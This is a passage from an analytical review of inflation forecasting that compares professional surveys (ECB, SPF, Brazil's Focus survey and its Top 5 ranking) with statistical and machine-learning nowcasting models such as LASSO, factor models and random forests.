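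The ECB has put similar questions to its panel every five years since 2008. Meyler and Rubene reported on the first round in *Results of a special questionnaire for participants in the ECB Survey*. They found that respondents widely used both structural and time-series models, and that judgement also played a key role. Respondents mostly produced their assumptions about other variables in house. Differences between those assumptions are one reason forecasters' errors are not perfectly correlated, which is why averaging their forecasts helps.

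In the latest round, from the fourth quarter of 2023, 41 institutions replied. For inflation up to a year ahead, 24% said their forecasts were essentially model-based. Most of the others use judgement to adjust a model's output, and about 30% of inflation forecasts across all horizons are based mainly on judgement. The general pattern has changed little since 2008, except that judgement now plays a larger part in long-term forecasts. It also played a larger part at shorter horizons in 2013 and 2023, the two rounds that followed a crisis, when one would expect forecasters to trust their models least.

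Respondents' models are fairly simple, and single equations are still the most common choice. Most respondents (83%) use several models, usually because different ones suit different variables or horizons. More than 70% said they did not consistently use newer methods such as machine learning, big data and web-scraping, and those who did mostly wanted a signal about the near term. Use of these methods has very likely grown since 2023, but the answers still make it seem less likely that respondents owe their accuracy to large private collections of prices.

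The share of respondents whose models allow for structural breaks or changing coefficients rose from around a third in 2013 and 2018 to 57% in 2023. Three-quarters of them do so by judgement. When respondents review their past errors, the most common single response is to change their judgement, although the various ways of changing the model are more common combined.

All this applies only loosely to the nowcast, because the ECB's shortest category covers everything up to a year ahead. It groups a bank economist who forecasts next week's release from a spreadsheet of gasoline prices and tariffs with one who forecasts inflation next autumn. The answers also describe general habits, and as Clements and colleagues note, we generally do not know how respondents made any particular forecast. A respondent who says "model plus judgement" may have added 0.01 points or 0.30, with or without a good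 reason.

### Do surveys adapt faster when the economy changes?

Ang and colleagues suggested that surveys forecast better partly because respondents adapt quickly to major changes. Clements thought this too general to be useful and tried to explain how respondents adapt. He started with the pull towards an outdated average that probably also hurt Faust and Wright's models. After inflation has fallen, a model's forecasts stay too high until enough new data have diluted the old, while a respondent who believes that the central bank has brought inflation down for good can lower their forecast at once.

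He compared the SPF median with an autoregression, a model that uses only the series' own past. He re-estimated the model each quarter on data going back to 1947. For CPI inflation in surveys from 1981 to 2007, the survey's mean squared error was 41% of the model's in the current quarter and 72% in the next. By four quarters after the current one, the model was slightly ahead. When he used forecasts from the previous quarter's survey instead, the survey's early lead generally narrowed but survived, so fresher data explain part of it.

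If the survey beats the model because respondents adapt quickly, its advantage should be largest when they have just changed their long-run view. Clements found some evidence of this for GDP and most of its components, but none for CPI inflation. The estimated effect for inflation was close to zero (p = 0.91), and the survey was more accurate on average whether or not respondents had just changed their long-run view.

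This test may be too narrow to rule adaptation out. The survey's year-ahead forecast, which Clements took as the long-run view, fell from about 8% to about 2% over the period, while the model's barely moved. A model that keeps using an outdated average makes errors in every quarter, including those when nobody revises anything. So the model's slow adaptation could explain part of the survey's steady lead without showing up in the regression. But it would matter less for a nowcast than for a year-ahead forecast, and the survey's lead was largest in the current quarter.

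Clements had more success with short-run departures from trend. If inflation was 2% last quarter and respondents expect 3% in the long run, a smooth path stays between the two. A forecast of 1.5% for the current quarter bucks the trend, and one of 3.5% overshoots it. He replaced such forecasts with the nearest limit, here 2% or 3%, and measured how much accuracy was lost. Replacing the forecasts that overshot raised the median forecast's mean squared error for current-quarter CPI inflation by 45 to 57%, depending on which figure he used for last quarter's inflation. Replacing those that bucked the trend raised it by 14 to 32%. For the next quarter, the losses were at most about 10% and 1%, respectively.

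One such departure came in the fourth quarter of 2008. Inflation had been running near 7% and respondents expected about 2% in the long run, but their median forecast for the quarter was below −3%. That forecast was still about six points too high, though any forecast between 2% and 7% would have been at least eleven points too high. Clements's accuracy figures end before this quarter, so his result does not depend on it.

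For headline inflation at the shortest horizons, respondents seem to gain most from recognising that the current quarter is unusual. They could recognise this from public information, such as a fall in oil prices or a tax announcement.

### Has anyone observed the private information?

Hardly any studies have observed respondents' private information directly. Most infer it from forecast accuracy, which is problematic. Boaretto and Medeiros say only that the Focus survey may contain private information, and their comparison of forecast errors cannot show whether it does.

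Clements comes closest to separating judgement from averaging, because he repeated his exercise on individual forecasters. Smoothing away their departures from trend made their CPI forecasts roughly 10 to 15% less accurate in mean squared error, so the departures contained useful information before averaging. A more careful regression confirmed this for the current quarter only. For the other variables, smoothing generally made individual forecasts more accurate, although the same departures had improved the median forecast. Individuals' judgement about GDP seems to contain both a useful signal and noise, much of which averaging removes.

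Goldstein and Gorodnichenko tried to separate the model respondents use from the adjustments they make to it. They regressed each SPF respondent's inflation forecast for one quarter on the same person's forecast for the quarter before. If respondents only applied a model in which a fixed share of inflation persists each quarter, the slope should be the same at every horizon. Instead, the slopes were much lower for the nearest quarters and rose towards a stable value about a year ahead. Goldstein and Gorodnichenko explain this by proposing that respondents adjust their forecasts using signals about the coming quarters, called *forward information*, and rely on the model further ahead, where they have no such signals.

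The pattern fits the idea that respondents know something specific about the near future. But forward information is a residual that includes whatever the simple model does not explain. Goldstein and Gorodnichenko's example is a central bank announcement, which is public. A private price survey, a published tariff and a hunch would be indistinguishable in their data.

Some traders evidently have a good idea of US economic figures before they are published. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta et al., 2017) examines stock and Treasury futures around data releases. Before nine of the 20 releases that move markets, prices began to move in the correct direction about half an hour early, and this drift made up about 40% of the total price adjustment. An earlier version of the paper (Kurov et al., 2016) attributed the drift to a mixture of leaks, proprietary data collection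 and clever reprocessing of public information. The study covers many kinds of release and provides little evidence about inflation in particular. Traders with an accurate forecast also have a good reason not to give it to a survey.

Superior forecasts are not necessarily evidence of private information. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes a predictor that gave its users an advantage even though it was built entirely from information that was common knowledge before the announcement. Econometricians, like market participants, could therefore mistake careful work on public data for private information.

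The emails from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are a rare written record of large financial firms seeking private information and sometimes getting it. They don't show that those firms then forecast the CPI any better, and outsiders cannot match SPF responses to firms because the responses are anonymous. A proper test would need forecasters with and without a given private source, all answering on the same day, and a record of each one's adjustments and the reasons for them. There seems to be no such study for Focus, the SPF or Blue Chip.

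Model builders can partly solve the problem by adding the available survey to their predictors, as Boaretto and Medeiros do. The model then benefits from what respondents knew when they last answered, such as a private price survey, a tariff announcement or a correct hunch, but not from anything they have learned since.

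## How much does a few days' revision improve the survey?

A model run on the last business day of the month can use everything published up to that day, but the latest survey available then is several days old. In Brazil we can measure how much those days improve the survey, because the central bank records the Focus consensus every business day and later releases the whole series. Boaretto and Medeiros compared the older survey with the consensus recorded on the day of the forecast, for forecasts made from January 2014 to June 2022. The extra days reduced the survey's error by about 7% for the nowcast, 3% for the next month and almost nothing beyond that.

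### A month in the Focus survey

At 5 pm each business day, the central bank's system calculates the median and other statistics from the forecasts on file. Forecasts entered later count towards the next day's figures. A forecast expires after 30 days, so respondents who have not changed their minds must still log in and confirm it to stay in the consensus. Marques writes in *Central Bank of Brazil's market expectations system* that the weekly report comes out on Monday at 8:30 am and covers forecasts held at 5 pm on the previous Friday. The public also has to wait until Monday for the daily figures, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Sistema Expectativas de Mercado* (2016).

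The calendar below is for an illustrative February that ends on a Wednesday. The release dates are the most common ones according to *Incentive-driven Inattention* (Giacomini, Gaglianone and colleagues, 2019), a study of when Focus respondents change their forecasts.

| Date | Event | Days before the February IPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8 February | IPCA for January | 28 |
| Wednesday 21 February, 5 pm | Deadline for the central bank's accuracy ranking | 15 |
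| Thursday 22 February | IPCA-15 for February | 14 |
| Friday 23 February, 5 pm | Cut-off for Monday's report | 13 |
| Monday 26 February, 8:30 am | Report with Friday's consensus | 10 |
| Wednesday 28 February | The model runs | 8 |
| Monday 5 March, 8:30 am | New report, and the daily figures for the previous week | 3 |
| Thursday 8 March | IPCA for February | 0 |

When the model runs on 28 February, the available survey is the consensus of 23 February. The ex-post survey is the consensus of 28 February, which nobody outside the central bank can see until 5 March. The ex-post survey is therefore five days newer, or three business days.

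The gap varies from month to month. If the last business day is a Monday, the forecasts in that morning's report are one business day old, and if it is a Friday, the forecasts in the latest report are a week old. Friday is the most common case, because months that end on a Saturday or Sunday also have their last business day on a Friday. Ignoring public holidays, the average gap is about 5.6 calendar days, or 3.6 business days.

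The weekday also affects what respondents can learn in the meantime. In the February example, they see new fuel prices on Monday and perhaps the IGP-M, but the IPCA-15 has already come out by the cut-off. When the month's last business day is a Friday, the cut-off falls between the 19th and the 24th, and the IPCA-15 may come out after it. Only the ex-post survey can then reflect the IPCA-15, which is the best single guide to the month's inflation. Those months may well account for a large part of the average gain.

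All this depends on the daily figures being released on Mondays. If the delay is now only the one business day that Schnorrenberger and colleagues reported, users today have a much more recent survey than the one in Boaretto and Medeiros's comparison, and the gap between the two benchmarks has nearly closed.

### What the extra days are worth

The table shows the RMSE of the ex-post survey divided by that of the available survey.

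| Horizon | Whole period | January 2014 to February 2020 | March 2020 to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| h = 1 | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| h = 2 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| h = 3 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

From h = 3 to h = 11, the ratio for the whole period stays between 0.999 and 1.001. The ratios barely changed even though the pandemic considerably altered the behavior of Brazilian prices. Boaretto and Medeiros count 114 forecasts at each horizon, but the dates they give span only 102 months.

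In all three columns, the gains at h = 0, 1 and 2 are significant at the 5% level or better in a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test. Even a 0.7% improvement passes because the two surveys contain mostly the same forecasts. Their errors rise and fall together, so the difference between their losses varies little from month to month and a very small average difference is detectable. The 2% advantage in the earlier invented example would have taken nearly 38 years to pass. The gains are probably real, but the test doesn't measure whether they are large enough for anyone to notice.

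### How large are the revisions?

The fall in the error also tells us roughly how far the consensus moved. The algebra is the same as for experts and a model, with the ex-post survey $f_X$ in the experts' place and the available survey $f_A$ in the model's. If respondents use their information efficiently, the revision $r = f_X - f_A$ is uncorrelated with the error that remains, and so

$\text{MSE}_A - \text{MSE}_X = E[r^2]$

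The right-hand side is the average squared revision, which is the variance of the revision if revisions average zero. Here we need to assume only that respondents know on Wednesday what they knew on Friday. This is much easier to accept than the assumption we needed for the comparison with a model, that the experts knew everything in the model.

At h = 0 the mean squared error fell by 13% (1 − 0.933²). The typical revision was therefore 0.36 (√0.13) times the RMSE of the available survey. If that RMSE was 0.10 percentage points, the consensus typically moved by 0.036 points, which lowered the RMSE only to 0.093.

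The same calculation for h = 1 and h = 2 needs the survey's RMSE at those horizons relative to the nowcast's. Boaretto and Medeiros express every result as a ratio to the available survey, but their forecast from the historical average of inflation allows an estimate, because its RMSE should be about the same at all three horizons. That RMSE was 3.12 times the survey's at h = 0, 1.34 times at h = 1 and 1.08 times at h = 2, so the survey's own RMSE must have been about 2.3 times as large at h = 1 as at h = 0, and 2.9 times as large at h = 2. The table applies these multiples to an assumed nowcast RMSE of 0.10 points.

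| Horizon | Fall in mean squared error | RMSE of available survey (points) | Implied typical revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 13.0% | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| h = 1 | 5.5% | 0.23 | 0.055 |
| h = 2 | 1.4% | 0.29 | 0.034 |

Respondents seem to have revised next month's forecast by more than the nowcast, even though the percentage gain was less than half as large. Boaretto and Medeiros explain the fading gain by saying that very relevant news about distant months is unlikely to emerge within a few days. This is convincing from h = 3 onwards, where there is no gain. Between h = 0 and h = 1, though, the percentage gain shrinks mainly because the initial error is much larger at h = 1.

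The announcement of next month's electricity surcharge may well come after the available survey has closed and before the model runs. It can change the forecast for h = 1 considerably without changing the nowcast.

### Why do so many respondents revise on the same day?

These estimates assume that the consensus reflects what respondents know on the day. But many respondents have not updated their forecasts for a week or more, and a competition partly determines when they update.

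Each month the central bank publishes a "Top 5" ranking of the institutions with the most accurate forecasts, and the winners usually advertise their success. Only the forecast on file on one day of the month, the *reference date*, counts. For the IPCA, this is the last business day before the IPCA-15 comes out, and the bank announces the dates before the year begins. Marques gives the rule for the short-term ranking, which averages an institution's absolute errors over six months:

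$\psi_R = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=N-5}^{N}\left|\pi_t - f_{R,t}\right|$

Here $f_{R,t}$ is institution $R$'s nowcast for month $t$ on that month's reference date, and $N$ is the latest month. An institution with no valid forecast on a reference date normally receives the largest error anyone made. In the ranking for February 2017, the two joint winners had an average error of 0.0717 percentage points and the institution in fifth place had 0.0867. An extra error of 0.09 points in a single month would have dropped a winner to fifth.

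A medium-term ranking gives respondents a reason to update their forecasts for later months on the same day. It scores four successive forecasts of each month's inflation and gives the earliest the most weight. The competition still exists, and Banco Central do Brasil's *Focus Top 5 Mensal / Reunião / Trimestral / Móvel* (2026) lists the winners for January 2026.

Giacomini and colleagues obtained the anonymous individual forecasts for 132 months from January 2004. An average of 85 forecasters took part. About 10% of them changed their nowcast on an ordinary day, and 42% did on the reference date. Marques found nearly the same rates. Out of about 120 active accounts, an average of 13 institutions updated per day and 50 on reference dates.

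To separate the influences on timing, Giacomini and colleagues estimated how much each kind of day raised the probability that a forecaster would update:

| Kind of day | Increase in the probability of an update (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reference date | 38.9 |
| Day before the reference date | 18.8 |
| Release of the IPCA-15 | 12.1 |
| Friday | 11.2 |
| Monday | 8.7 |
| Release of the minutes of the central bank's rate-setting meeting | 5.9 |

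The Friday habit that Garcia and colleagues describe does show up, but the ranking has a much stronger effect.

The rush to update comes on the reference date, one day before the most useful data, the IPCA-15. Forecasters who updated on the day of the IPCA-15 improved their accuracy by 34 percentage points more than on an ordinary day, compared with 7 points more for those who updated on the reference date. Only 0.65% of the sample involved updates on both days. In the February calendar, a large share of the forecasts in the report of 26 February would date from the 21st and take no account of the IPCA-15 published on the 22nd. Some of the ex-post survey's advantage probably comes from respondents taking account of a release that was already public when the available survey closed.

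The ranking appears to improve the survey rather than make it worse. Giacomini and colleagues fitted a model in which forecasters decide each day whether an update is worth their time and, if so, how much attention to give it. In the fitted model, the average forecaster's mean squared error falls 26%, from 0.0205 on the day before the reference date to 0.0152 on the date itself. If only the usual number of forecasters had updated, but with the extra care they take for the competition, the error would have fallen to 0.0189. About 70% of the improvement therefore comes from more people updating and 30% from greater attention.

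They also simulated other timetables. Moving the reference date to the day of the IPCA-15 would increase that day's improvement by 31% but reduce the sum of the daily errors over the month by only 3%. Without any competition, the survey would be less accurate overall, even if forecasters made as many updates and spread them over other days. These figures describe individual forecasters, whose errors partly cancel out in the consensus, so they are not directly comparable with the 13% fall in Boaretto and Medeiros's results.

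There is little sign that competition also tempts respondents to submit extreme forecasts in the hope of being right when nobody else is. Giacomini and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed less on the reference date, and Marques found that the best-ranked institutions rarely had forecasts in the tails of the distribution. Such exaggeration would make the gain from a few days look too large, because later revisions would partly undo it.

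### What if many of the forecasts are stale?

If only some respondents have updated, the consensus has not moved as far as their information justifies. Suppose that everyone starts with the same forecast, that a share $\lambda$ of respondents then revises it fully in the light of the latest news, and that the rest do nothing. Let $V$ be the variance of the full revision. The mean forecast moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, so the neglected news still adds $(1-\lambda)^2V$ to its mean squared error. The fall in mean squared error is therefore

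$\text{MSE}_A - \text{MSE}_X = V - (1-\lambda)^2V = \lambda(2-\lambda)V$

If a random 10% of respondents update each day, about a third will have updated after 3.6 business days. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the observed 13% fall in mean squared error is only 56% of the fall from a complete update. If everyone had updated, the mean squared error would have fallen by 23%, and the RMSE by about 12% instead of 7%.

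If the available survey has an RMSE of 0.10 points, the typical revision to the nowcast should be about 0.036 points if the consensus is efficient, but only about 0.016 if two-thirds of the forecasts are stale. Readers can compare these figures with the central bank's daily series. The 0.016 figure is only a rough guide because the Focus consensus is a median, which need not move exactly a third of the way when a third of respondents revise. Still, the calculation suggests that 13% could understate the value of a few days' news to an attentive forecaster.

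### Which survey should a model beat?

The right benchmark depends on who is using the forecast. An investor who needs a forecast on the last business day can choose between the model and the latest published report, so that report is the relevant comparison. According to Marques, the central bank's system generates daily reports for the members of the rate-setting committee, so they can see that day's survey forecasts before the public does. A model that could beat only last Friday's consensus would be of little use to them.

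A test of whether a model forecasts better than professionals should also use the ex-post survey, because its forecasts date from the same time as the model's. A nowcast with an RMSE 5% below that of the available survey has an RMSE 0.95/0.933, or 1.02, times that of the ex-post survey, so the respondents were slightly more accurate by the time the model ran. The same is true of any nowcast with a ratio to the available survey between 0.933 and 1, including Boaretto and Medeiros's best ones for the whole period. Such nowcasts may beat the available survey only because they use newer data. At h = 1 the corresponding range is only 0.972 to 1, and at h = 2 the choice of benchmark hardly matters.

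A model that includes the available survey among its predictors can beat it even more easily, because it only needs to add some of the news since the survey. Readers have to check which survey a study uses before comparing its results with those of other studies. For example, *Essays concerning inflation forecasting* (Boaretto, 2023) measures errors against the available survey in all three essays.

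Marques found that the median forecast of the five top-ranked institutions was not consistently more accurate than the whole group's at short horizons between 2006 and 2012, even though those five updated every 7 days on average, compared with every 12 for the others. He made the comparison on reference dates, when many of the others had just updated too, so the top five's fresher forecasts may give them a larger advantage on other days.

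Even the ex-post survey records the consensus well before the release. Respondents can keep revising until the IPCA comes out, and the most complete data on the month, the full-month IPC-S and Fipe indices, arrive only in the last week or so before then. In the February example, the report of 5 March contains forecasts from 2 March, two days after the model ran and six days before the release. Forecasters can also rerun a model with the new data. Five days before the release, Garcia and colleagues' best model and the Focus survey were virtually tied.

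## Can machine-learning models beat the Focus survey in Brazil?

Machine-learning models have roughly matched the Focus survey in nowcasts of the IPCA, and have sometimes beaten it in forecasts one and two months ahead. But the most accurate ones use the survey's forecast as a predictor, and much of their advantage dates from the inflation surge that followed the start of the pandemic.

### From ninety series to one forecast

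Garcia and colleagues gave their models 93 candidate series: 59 covered areas such as prices, jobs, trade and public finances, and 34 came from the Focus survey. Boaretto and Medeiros used 89 series plus the survey, with three monthly values of each, or about 270 candidates in all. Their first forecasts used only about 120 months of data. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than months, and even with somewhat fewer coefficients it mostly fits random variation in the past data.

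Most of the methods use a linear equation, with separate coefficients for each horizon:

$\pi_{t+h} = \beta' x_t + u_{t+h}$

Here $x_t$ contains the values of all candidate predictors on the forecast date, $\beta$ contains their coefficients, and $u_{t+h}$ is the error. The researcher estimates $\beta$ on past months, inserts the latest data to get a forecast, and repeats the procedure a month later. The methods differ in how they constrain $\beta$.

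LASSO adds a penalty to the usual sum of squared errors:

$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\left\{\sum_{t}\left(\pi_{t+h}-\beta' x_t\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{q}|\beta_j|\right\}$

Each of the $q$ coefficients now adds a penalty proportional to its size, so a predictor stays in the equation only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer predictors. Boaretto and Medeiros chose $\lambda$ with an information criterion, a score that improves with fit and worsens with each extra variable. They also capped the number of predictors at the square root of the number of months, a limit of about 11 at the start of their sample.

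If the predictors are uncorrelated and have the same scale, LASSO moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount and drops the predictors whose coefficients reach zero. Suppose the least-squares coefficients are 0.70 on the survey, 0.12 on a price index and 0.03 on industrial production. With a reduction of 0.05, they become 0.65, 0.07 and 0. LASSO has dropped industrial production, as intended, but it has also reduced the survey's coefficient by as much as the price index's, although the survey is a much better predictor.

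Adaptive LASSO corrects this with a second round in which each coefficient has its own penalty weight:

$w_j = \left(|\hat\beta_j^{\text{LASSO}}| + 1/\sqrt{T}\right)^{-1}$

With 108 months, the weights in the example are 1.3, 6.0 and 10.4. If each coefficient is now reduced by 0.01 times its weight, the coefficients become 0.69, 0.06 and 0, so the survey keeps almost its full coefficient. The term $1/\sqrt{T}$ lets predictors that LASSO dropped in the first round return. Garcia and colleagues used a variant that also chooses how strongly the weights differ based on the data.

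Factor models combine the predictors instead of choosing among them. Many series rise and fall together, so a few weighted averages, called factors, can summarise most of their movement, and the forecasting equation uses those. But the factor that best summarises the whole dataset may have little to do with inflation. Boaretto and Medeiros used adaptive LASSO to choose among the factors and found that it rarely selected the first and largest one. A *target* factor model builds the factors only from series that pass a preliminary test as predictors of inflation.

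Complete subset regression averages the forecasts of many small regressions. Garcia and colleagues ranked the candidate predictors by how well each predicts inflation, kept the best 25, ran a regression on every set of four, and averaged the 12,650 forecasts. Each predictor appears in 16% of the regressions and its coefficient counts as zero in the others, so its average coefficient is much smaller than in a single regression. This suits data with many weak predictors and no strong one.

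A random forest is a nonlinear model made up of regression trees, which sort past months into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the survey forecast was above 0.6% and whether the currency had fallen. Each tree's forecast is the average inflation of the past months in the same group as the current month. Boaretto and Medeiros grew 500 trees on resampled versions of the data, considered a random third of the predictors at each split, and averaged the trees' forecasts. A forest can pick up thresholds that a linear equation misses. But it can only approximate a straight line with a series of steps, which is a serious handicap when one predictor is already within about 0.1 percentage points of actual inflation.

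### A tie at five days, a lead at thirty-five

Garcia and colleagues estimated each model on the previous nine years of data. The table shows the RMSE, in percentage points, of their 48 forecasts per horizon from 2012 to 2015.

| Forecast | h = 0, five days before publication | h = 1, a month earlier | h = 2, two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus median | 0.095 | 0.183 | 0.239 |
| Focus, five top-ranked institutions | 0.096 | 0.169 | 0.232 |
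| LASSO | 0.095 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.098 | 0.158 | 0.220 |
| Complete subset regression | 0.105 | 0.164 | 0.204 |
| Target factor model | 0.133 | 0.219 | 0.242 |
| Random forest | 0.143 | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| Autoregression | 0.230 | 0.289 | 0.326 |

Five days before publication, LASSO and the survey are equally accurate. A month earlier, adaptive LASSO's error is 14% smaller than the survey's, and at h = 2 complete subset regression's is 15% smaller. These gains are sizeable, but 48 months are too few to establish them. Garcia and colleagues used a *model confidence set*, which removes the worst forecasts one at a time until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable. The Focus median stayed in the set at every monthly horizon.

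As a check, they re-estimated the models on ten years of data and forecast only 2014 and 2015. Adaptive LASSO was again the most accurate at h = 1, with an error of 0.176 against the survey's 0.214. The check is only partly independent because those 24 months make up half of the main sample.

The tie at h = 0 is less of an achievement than it looks because the inputs included the survey's median, mean and spread, as well as the forecasts of the top five institutions. LASSO kept very few predictors at the two shortest horizons, and Garcia and colleagues describe adaptive LASSO there as mostly a combination of specialists' forecasts. At longer horizons, the survey becomes less accurate, more of the other series become useful, and complete subset regression performs best.

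### Combined forecasts that look too good

Garcia and colleagues also averaged the forecasts that remained in the confidence set. The RMSE fell to 0.042 at h = 0, 0.071 at h = 1 and 0.080 at h = 2, less than half the survey's at each horizon. Because they had used the forecast errors to choose which forecasts to average, these figures had look-ahead bias. When they chose the set on the first 36 months and scored the average on the last 12, the RMSEs were 0.043, 0.093 and 0.102. A simple average of every forecast had RMSEs of 0.075, 0.162 and 0.223 over the same 12 months.

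That check deals with the hindsight, but the results are hard to believe for another reason. Averaging helps this much only if errors cancel out, and Garcia and colleagues report that the survey's errors were negatively correlated with those of every model. The LASSO forecasts' errors should instead be strongly and positively correlated with the survey's, because forecasts of the same month all miss whatever nobody could foresee, and the LASSO forecasts consisted largely of Focus forecasts.

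The results look much as they would if someone had recorded the survey errors with the wrong sign. At h = 0, the confidence set held five models and two Focus forecasts. The table shows what the RMSE of the average would be if all the errors in the set moved exactly together, first with the correct signs and then with the two Focus errors reversed.

| RMSE of the average (points) | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
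|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.042 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Errors move together, correct signs | 0.104 | 0.174 | 0.232 |
| Errors move together, Focus errors reversed | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.075 |

The last row is close to the published figures at all three horizons. This doesn't prove there was a mistake, but Garcia and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can check. Until someone reruns the averages, they are poor evidence that combined forecasts halve the survey's error. Such a mistake would not affect the results for individual models, because squaring an error removes its sign.

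### Measured against two versions of the survey

Boaretto and Medeiros use a longer sample than Garcia and colleagues and, unlike them, distinguish the available survey from the ex-post survey. The figures below are RMSEs relative to the available survey for the whole period, with the nowcasts made about ten days before publication.

| Forecast | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-post survey | 0.933 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
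| Factor model | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.966 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.978 |
| Hybrid Phillips curve | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.972 |
| Complete subset regression | 0.961 | 0.927 | 0.962 |
| Autoregression with survey and seasonal terms | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| Average of the models and the survey | 1.201 | 0.989 | 0.952 |
| Random forest | 1.665 | 1.110 | 1.025 |
| Plain autoregression | 2.534 | 1.260 | 1.053 |

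At h = 0, the best model closes 85% of the gap in error between the available survey and the ex-post survey (0.057 out of 0.067), but its error is still about 1% larger than that of the same-day ex-post survey. At h = 1 and h = 2, several models beat the ex-post survey. Complete subset regression has a 4.6% smaller error at h = 1, and the average of the models and the survey has a 4.1% smaller error at h = 2. Boaretto and Medeiros tested the models only against the available survey, so it is unclear whether these leads over the ex-post survey are due to chance.

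The plain autoregression uses only past inflation, and its nowcast error is 2.534 times the survey's. Adding the available survey and a term for each calendar month cuts that ratio to 0.970. The survey must account for most of the fall, since the resulting error is so close to the survey's own. The other 89 series and the more elaborate methods reduce the error by only another 3%.

Even that last step does not require machine learning. The hybrid Phillips curve in the table is an ordinary regression on past inflation, the survey, an index of economic activity and the exchange rate, and it does as well as adaptive LASSO at h = 0. The larger dataset is more useful at h = 1, where complete subset regression improves on the autoregression with survey and seasonal terms by 5.5%.

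Boaretto and Medeiros also forecast the components of the index separately and added them up, hoping each would be easier to predict than the total. They used three broad categories, then nine groups, then 19 subgroups. This made the nowcasts worse, probably because the survey data they used forecast only total inflation. Adaptive LASSO's ratio rose from 0.944 for the whole index to 1.223 with nine groups and 1.380 with 19 subgroups. The survey is an excellent predictor of the total but a poor one of components such as clothing prices.

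The significance tests call for some caution because Boaretto and Medeiros tested 42 models separately against the survey, counting each method once for every level of detail. At h = 0, four of them beat the available survey at the 5% level. If all 42 were exactly as accurate as the survey, about two would do so by chance. Most are clearly worse, so four is stronger evidence than that comparison suggests. But the four share their main predictor, so they probably amount to a single finding.

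Data revisions can hardly have helped adaptive LASSO, because it almost never chose the activity series, the ones for which first releases were missing. Revisions may have helped the hybrid Phillips curve, which always includes the activity index. Boaretto and Medeiros's study has circulated as a working paper since 2023 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

### Before and after March 2020

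The averages for the whole period hide two very different records. The first covers 74 months and the second only 28.

| Forecast | h = 0, to Feb 2020 | h = 0, from Mar 2020 | h = 1, to Feb 2020 | h = 1, from Mar 2020 | h = 2, to Feb 2020 | h = 2, from Mar 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-post survey | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Factor model | 0.990 | 0.894 | 0.970 | 0.896 | 1.001 | 0.939 |
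| Adaptive LASSO | 0.990 | 0.896 | 0.979 | 0.922 | 1.009 | 0.954 |
| Autoregression with survey and seasonal terms | 1.015 | 0.924 | 1.067 | 0.904 | 1.081 | 0.915 |
| Plain autoregression | 2.781 | 2.264 | 1.466 | 1.060 | 1.225 | 0.904 |
| Average of past inflation | 3.309 | 2.915 | 1.492 | 1.203 | 1.246 | 0.948 |

Boaretto and Medeiros found that through February 2020, no model significantly beat the available survey for the current month (h = 0), and none came near the ex-post survey. One month ahead (h = 1), the factor model roughly tied with the ex-post survey. From March 2020, adaptive LASSO's nowcast error was 10% below the available survey's and 4% below the ex-post survey's.

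The three periods' ratios imply that about half of the survey's total squared nowcast error came from those 28 later months, which make up just over a quarter of the sample. The same months account for about nine-tenths of adaptive LASSO's gain across the whole period.

A relative RMSE can fall because the model gets better or because the survey gets worse, and the bottom rows of the table suggest that the survey got worse. At h = 2, the simple average of past inflation went from 25% worse than the survey to 5% better, though such a simple method can hardly have improved. According to Boaretto and Medeiros, respondents first overestimated inflation after the pandemic began and then systematically underestimated it. At h = 1, their forecasts were far off the December 2020 peak, which adaptive LASSO predicted well.

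The survey is therefore not essential to a model at every horizon. From March 2020, a plain autoregression without the survey had a smaller error at h = 2 than either the factor model or adaptive LASSO. The survey was still indispensable for nowcasts in that period, since the same autoregression's error was more than twice that of the survey respondents.

Boaretto and Medeiros suggest several reasons why the models did poorly in the earlier years. The models had little data to learn from, and the jump in inflation in 2015 and the rapid fall from late 2016 were hard to anticipate. From 2017 inflation stayed close to the central bank's target, which left little room to improve on the survey.

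The later sample is short, and its monthly forecast errors are not independent. If respondents underestimated inflation for a year and a half, that is closer to one mistake than to 18 separate ones. By the tests' standards, this is strong evidence that the models are better, but a forecaster would want to see them beat the survey again in another inflation surge.

Forecasters could not have picked the later best performers in advance either. From March 2020, the best forecast at h = 1 came from an autoregression with survey and seasonal terms for each of the nine groups in the index, with a relative RMSE of 0.767. Up to February 2020, the same method had a relative RMSE of 1.305, so a sensible forecaster would have discarded it.

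### Weekly nowcasts with fewer predictors

Schnorrenberger and colleagues instead used only 20 predictors, chosen for being timely. These include price indices published during the month, weekly fuel prices, daily financial data and the Focus median. The nowcasts run from January 2013 to December 2022. The survey figure used as the benchmark is only about one business day old, so it is close to an ex-post survey.

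The table gives RMSEs relative to the Focus median. The number of days to publication is for December 2022. Ridge regression, like LASSO, shrinks coefficients, but it never drops a predictor.

| Nowcast made on | Days before publication | Focus, top five | LASSO | Ridge | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | 33 | 0.932 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 1.027 |
| Day 15 | 26 | 1.014 | 0.865 | 0.879 | 1.089 |
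| Day 22 | 19 | 0.942 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 1.247 |
| End of month | 10 | 0.951 | 0.915 | 0.974 | 1.399 |

LASSO beats the survey by 13.5 to 17% on the first three dates, and all three gains are significant. By the end of the month, its lead falls to 8.5% and is no longer significant. Schnorrenberger and colleagues think respondents update more often as the price indices come out, which leaves the model less room to improve on their forecasts. On day 8, the gain from the standard shrinkage methods is about 0.045 percentage points.

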